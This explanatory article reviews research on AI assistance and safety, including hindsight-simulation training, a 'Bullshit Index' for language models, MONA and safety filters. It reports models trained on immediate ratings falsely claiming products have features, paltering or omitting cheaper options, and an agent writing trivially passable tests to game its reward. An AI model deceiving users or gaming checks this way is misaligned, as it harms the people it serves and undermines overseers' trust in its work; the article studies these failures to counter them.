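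The test had 33 participants, most of whom had never flown a drone, in three groups of 11. They steered a simulated drone through 12 gates while software handled thrust and pitch. Each person flew two laps alone, then up to 15 coached laps, then two more alone. One comparison group had help that faded on a fixed schedule. The other had a minimal-intervention assistant, modeled on the human-centered safety filter, that changed the learner's commands only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course. The table compares the solo laps before and after coaching. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the coaching had no effect.

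| Type of help | Lap time | Failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned coach | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed fading | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Minimal intervention | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

People who practiced with the minimal-intervention assistant did not reliably improve on either measure. They were also more likely than those who practiced with the learned coach to say that the AI had intervened too much, even though their assistant was built to intervene least. This fits the doubt about whether closeness measures agency.

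The evidence for the learned coach is weaker than the table suggests. The paper's abstract reports significant gains over the other methods, but direct comparisons between the groups gave p-values from 0.09 to 0.16, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The minimal-intervention assistant also did more than a safety filter would, because it helped complete the course as well as prevent crashes. The last test came right after practice, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasts.

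The study is also relevant to Hu's outer layer. All three groups got the same on-screen display of the expert's command and the same spoken hints, such as "yaw slightly left". Fixed rules triggered the hints at most once every five seconds. These simple cues, combined with minimal intervention, did not reliably improve skill. Better-timed cues might help more, and the team suggests training the cues and the physical help together.

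Srivastava and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. It estimates how much better a learner would do from each situation with help than without it, and takes a large gap as a sign that the learner can improve there. It then guides the learner towards those situations and reduces the help once they arrive. The team tested it with 60 people, half on a simulated racetrack and half on parallel parking. On the racetrack, unassisted lap times improved about five times as much after practice with this method as after practice with ordinary blended control. However, the blended control weighted the machine's input at 80%, which is far more help than a safety filter provides. Learners who practiced alone improved their lap times even more than those using the new method, but they had more than twice as many collisions while practicing.

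## Applying the ideas to language-model assistants

Hu's collaborators Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fernández Fisac linked road traffic to conversation in *Human-AI Safety*. They wrote the paper without Hu, but they cite the Deception Game as evidence that software can learn to play safety games with incomplete information.

### A conversation as a safety game

In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. That advice is harmless when the child reads it, but a few steps later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe reply would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

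Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. The situation x becomes the AI's internal representation of the conversation, and the failure set contains every representation in which the AI judges that harm may have occurred. The AI chooses replies, while an imaginary adversary chooses the person's responses from a set that the AI considers possible. The safety value then follows from the same kind of equation as in the road-crossing example.

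They prove that a filter built this way keeps the conversation out of the failure set, whatever the underlying chatbot proposes. The proof assumes that the conversation starts from a safe point, that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback replies will work, and that the person responds only in expected ways.

These conditions are much harder to meet in conversation than on a road. A designer can cap a Segway rider's speed at 8 m/s, but nobody has a comparable cap for what people do after reading a reply. If the set of human responses the filter considers is too narrow, it leaves out the child with the metal bowl, but if it is too wide, it includes people who would cause an accident whatever the advice, and the filter blocks almost everything. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to predict responses and recognize hazards, but their evidence that the models can recognize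 hazards is a few exchanges with GPT-4. They expect such filters to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

### Why immediate ratings reward false hope

Hu's own work on assistants deals with training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more common. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that this training can teach an assistant to mislead. Kaiqu Liang of Princeton led the work, and Hu is the second of five authors.

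Their main test case is an online shop. A buyer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot which of three sets has it. The chatbot can read the product data, but the buyer can't. Buying a set without 8K resolution has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. Buying a suitable set has a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid. If the suitable sets cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one has a utility of 0.77.

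Suppose none of the sets has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the buyer leaves without a television and gets 0. If it instead claims that the cheapest set has 8K, and the buyer is 95% sure this is true, the buyer expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 but will get −1. A buyer who rates the chat before the television arrives will rate the lie higher than the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues call the buyer's expectation the *foresight value* and the expectation under a separate simulator the *hindsight value*:

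$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here s is the true state of the world, such as which sets have 8K, and z is the buyer's state of mind after the chat. U(s,z) is the average utility the buyer will get by acting on z when the world is s. The chatbot can change the buyer's beliefs b, which depend on z, but not the simulator's probabilities P, which don't. In the example, the probability of the 8K claim is 95% under b and zero under an accurate P.

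Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. The argument for it has five steps:

1. The value of advice depends on what happens after the person acts on it.
2. A rater who has not seen the outcome has to predict it, and the assistant's answer influences the prediction. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating without improving the outcome.
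3. In RLHS, a simulator produces the outcome from the facts and the person's decision, without access to the conversation.
4. The answer can then affect the outcome only by changing what the person does.
5. A false claim that leads to a bad purchase now lowers the rating, so training no longer rewards it.

The last step doesn't follow from independence alone. The rater still knows how the conversation went, so a charming manner can still raise the rating. The simulator can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because its answers can't affect them. But it may have an incentive to exploit them. If the simulator always overrates one brand, for example, the assistant can get better ratings by steering every buyer to that brand.

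*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a robustly capable agent will generalize in undesirable ways if its evaluator makes errors during training and the way those errors arise is learnable. Applying this result to RLHS is an inference, but it suggests that simulator errors may matter more as assistants improve.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model that normally simulated outcomes with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. Average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 after training on immediate ratings. This is encouraging, but a simulator in this shop only has to check whether a product has a listed feature.

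Advice about a career or an illness has consequences that take much longer to unfold. *RLHS* includes a proof that cutting the simulation off after N steps changes the difference in utility between two assistants by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The proof covers only the part of the future that the simulation omits. It says nothing about errors in the part the rater sees, and an early error can carry through all the later steps. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

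### What the shopping experiments found

The team trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and the outcome, then judged which of two conversations was better. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the simulated customer learned only whether the chosen item met the requirement.

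After training on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, so at least 71% of the simulated buyers must have bought something unsuitable. The model trained with partial hindsight had an average utility of 0.18. In one conversation, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the model trained with partial hindsight told the buyer that none had it.

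The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people across 10 shopping scenarios, assigning 10 people to each model in each scenario. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their item met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the team used these decisions to calculate the regret rate.

| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
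|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the best evidence for the diagnosis. People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, although one served them far worse. The differences in utility, regret and later ratings were all highly significant.

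The study is weaker evidence about assistants in ordinary use. Participants could only choose between asking about the feature, asking about the price and making a decision, and they received answers the team had generated in advance. A real buyer might press the chatbot or look up the specifications. The significance tests also draw on 200 people but only 10 scenarios, so they can't show how well the result holds across other products and conversations. Every scenario also had a requirement that was easy to check, which career advice rarely has.

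The training used no human ratings. To check the simulated rater, the team compared its choices with the majority choices of 30 people in each of 10 scenarios. All 10 matched, but that result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74%.

Other work gives mixed evidence about simulated people. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students with a particular misconception. After receiving feedback, they dropped the misconception and solved the problem afresh, and feedback that addressed the misconception had almost no more effect than feedback that didn't. A simulated buyer might likewise abandon a false belief that a real buyer would keep. But *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) found that gains from training on simulated patients held up when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the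 transcripts. Training helped in every clinical category, though by different amounts. That study tested training in simulation generally, so it supports using simulated people more than it supports hindsight feedback.

An assistant trained with partial hindsight can also mislead by omission. In one test, which Liang and colleagues present as a failure case, a buyer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the RLHS assistant mentioned only the $950 one. The buyer bought that one, which was suitable, for a utility of 0.81. Feedback about the chosen item alone would never reveal the cheaper alternative. The rater would discover the omission if shown the facts about every option, which the researchers call oracle hindsight, but people rarely learn that much about the options they passed up.

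The team also used TrustLLM, a set of tests of model trustworthiness, to check whether the effects spread beyond shopping. RLHS training on shopping alone raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on the hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while RLHF lowered it to 0.43. The model refused 62% of requests for private information before this training, 71% after RLHS and 58% after RLHF. The rate at which its answers shifted with the user's stated preferences, a measure of sycophancy, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667 after RLHS. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, so the sycophancy result may be noise.

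### Measuring indifference to truth

In a follow-up, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked what immediate ratings had done to the models' relation to the truth. Hu is again second author. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The paper's Bullshit Index compares what a model tells the user with what it appears to believe:

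$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, y is 1 if it tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it does not, and r is the correlation between p and y. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. An index near 0 means that they are closely linked, but a consistent liar would also score near 0, so only the sign of r distinguishes honesty from lying. To estimate p, the team asked the model a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of each answer.

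The paper reuses the shopping models from *RLHS*. When the product data did not show whether the cheapest item had the requested feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the data showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model's estimated beliefs did not worsen to the same extent, so the team concludes that the model still had the information but had become less committed to reporting it.

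The paper also counts four forms of bullshit:

- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent language with no useful content.
- *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.
- *Paltering* is the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risk.
- *Unverified claims* are confident assertions without evidence.

In the shop, RLHF increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. Paltering also became more harmful to buyers, with the associated utility loss growing from 0.49 to 0.89.

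The effect was much smaller on BullshitEval, a broader test the team built with 2,400 scenarios (100 assistant roles, each with four versions of the background information and six kinds of question). The four forms rose by only 7.9% to 9.9%. This makes sense because the models had trained in a shop where a false promise was an easy way to please the customer and the raters had no product data to check. The result shows that this kind of reward can have this effect, but not that every company's RLHF does.

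The counts of the four forms are also less reliable than the figures on false product claims. A language model did the counting, and human raters barely agreed on what counts, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases. There is also an inconsistency in the index. GPT-4o-mini is listed in an appendix with a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but by the paper's formula that correlation would give 0.52. A correlation of −0.048 would give 0.952, so the decimal point may be misplaced.

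### Evidence from real users

The models trained in both papers are now dated, and developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger commercial system, Anthropic's assistant Claude. The team, which includes Anthropic researchers, analyzed 1.5 million conversations to find ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

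In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users later expressed regret, for instance after sending personal messages that Claude had written for them. This fits the claim in *RLHS* that immediate ratings can miss later harm. But the data are observational, and Sharma and colleagues note that people may simply like to defer to an assistant. The study also didn't test hindsight feedback, so it supports *RLHS*'s account of the problem more than its proposed solution.

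### The case against rewarding outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend nearly the opposite approach for some future systems. In *MONA*, they argue that rewarding outcomes can teach an agent to manipulate how the outcome looks. In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. MONA instead rewards each step by how useful an overseer judges it will be, and the overseer does not see what the step led to. When the team let that judgment depend on outcomes, the cheating could return.

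The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix a single answer that flatters the user, which is close to the problem RLHS addresses, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems. RLHS works only if the assistant can't influence the simulated outcome except through the person's decision. A shopping chatbot meets that condition, but an agent that can edit the product data or write its own tests does not. The choice between foresight and hindsight therefore seems to depend on whether the agent can tamper with the evidence, though neither paper puts it this way.

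### Training for the average and filtering for the worst case

RLHS and the Deception Game both deal with beliefs that one side can manipulate. In the Deception Game's road crossing, the person's movements can mislead the robot about who it is facing, while in RLHS's shop, the assistant's answers can mislead the person about a product. Liang and colleagues don't draw this parallel, so it is an inference from the two designs.

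RLHS and safety filters offer quite different protection. RLHS raises the average rating over many conversations, so many slightly better answers can outweigh a few terrible ones. It also doesn't check answers once training ends. Even in the study where RLHS did well, the regret rate was 23%. A safety filter keeps working at run time and is designed for the worst case.

Bajcsy and Fisac have since helped build such a filter for language models, again without Hu. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to predict when an agent's action will lead to failure and to replace that action with a safer one. Most existing guardrails only block the output, which doesn't prevent a collision if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle.

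In simulated driving from text descriptions, the new filter's own driving failed in 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a version with direct access to the simulator's state and 68.2% for GPT-4o prompted to do the same job. The filter was also overconfident, correctly flagging only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempt would fail. These results are far from a worst-case guarantee. Pandya and colleagues say that their method needs a reliable simulator, which many uses of language models lack. RLHS has the same weakness. A developer could place a filter over an assistant trained with RLHS, but if both relied on the same simulator, they would share its errors.

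In the test closest to a conversation, the filter advised a simulated driver in words. Its interventions cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to urgent-sounding advice, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the exercise mainly tested persuasion. With the second driver, the filter stressed the danger and put its instruction in capital letters. That is useful if the danger is real, but training rewarded the filter for preventing crashes, not for describing the danger accurately. RLHS has a similar gap, since it may not penalize the assistant for a false statement that leads to a good purchase.
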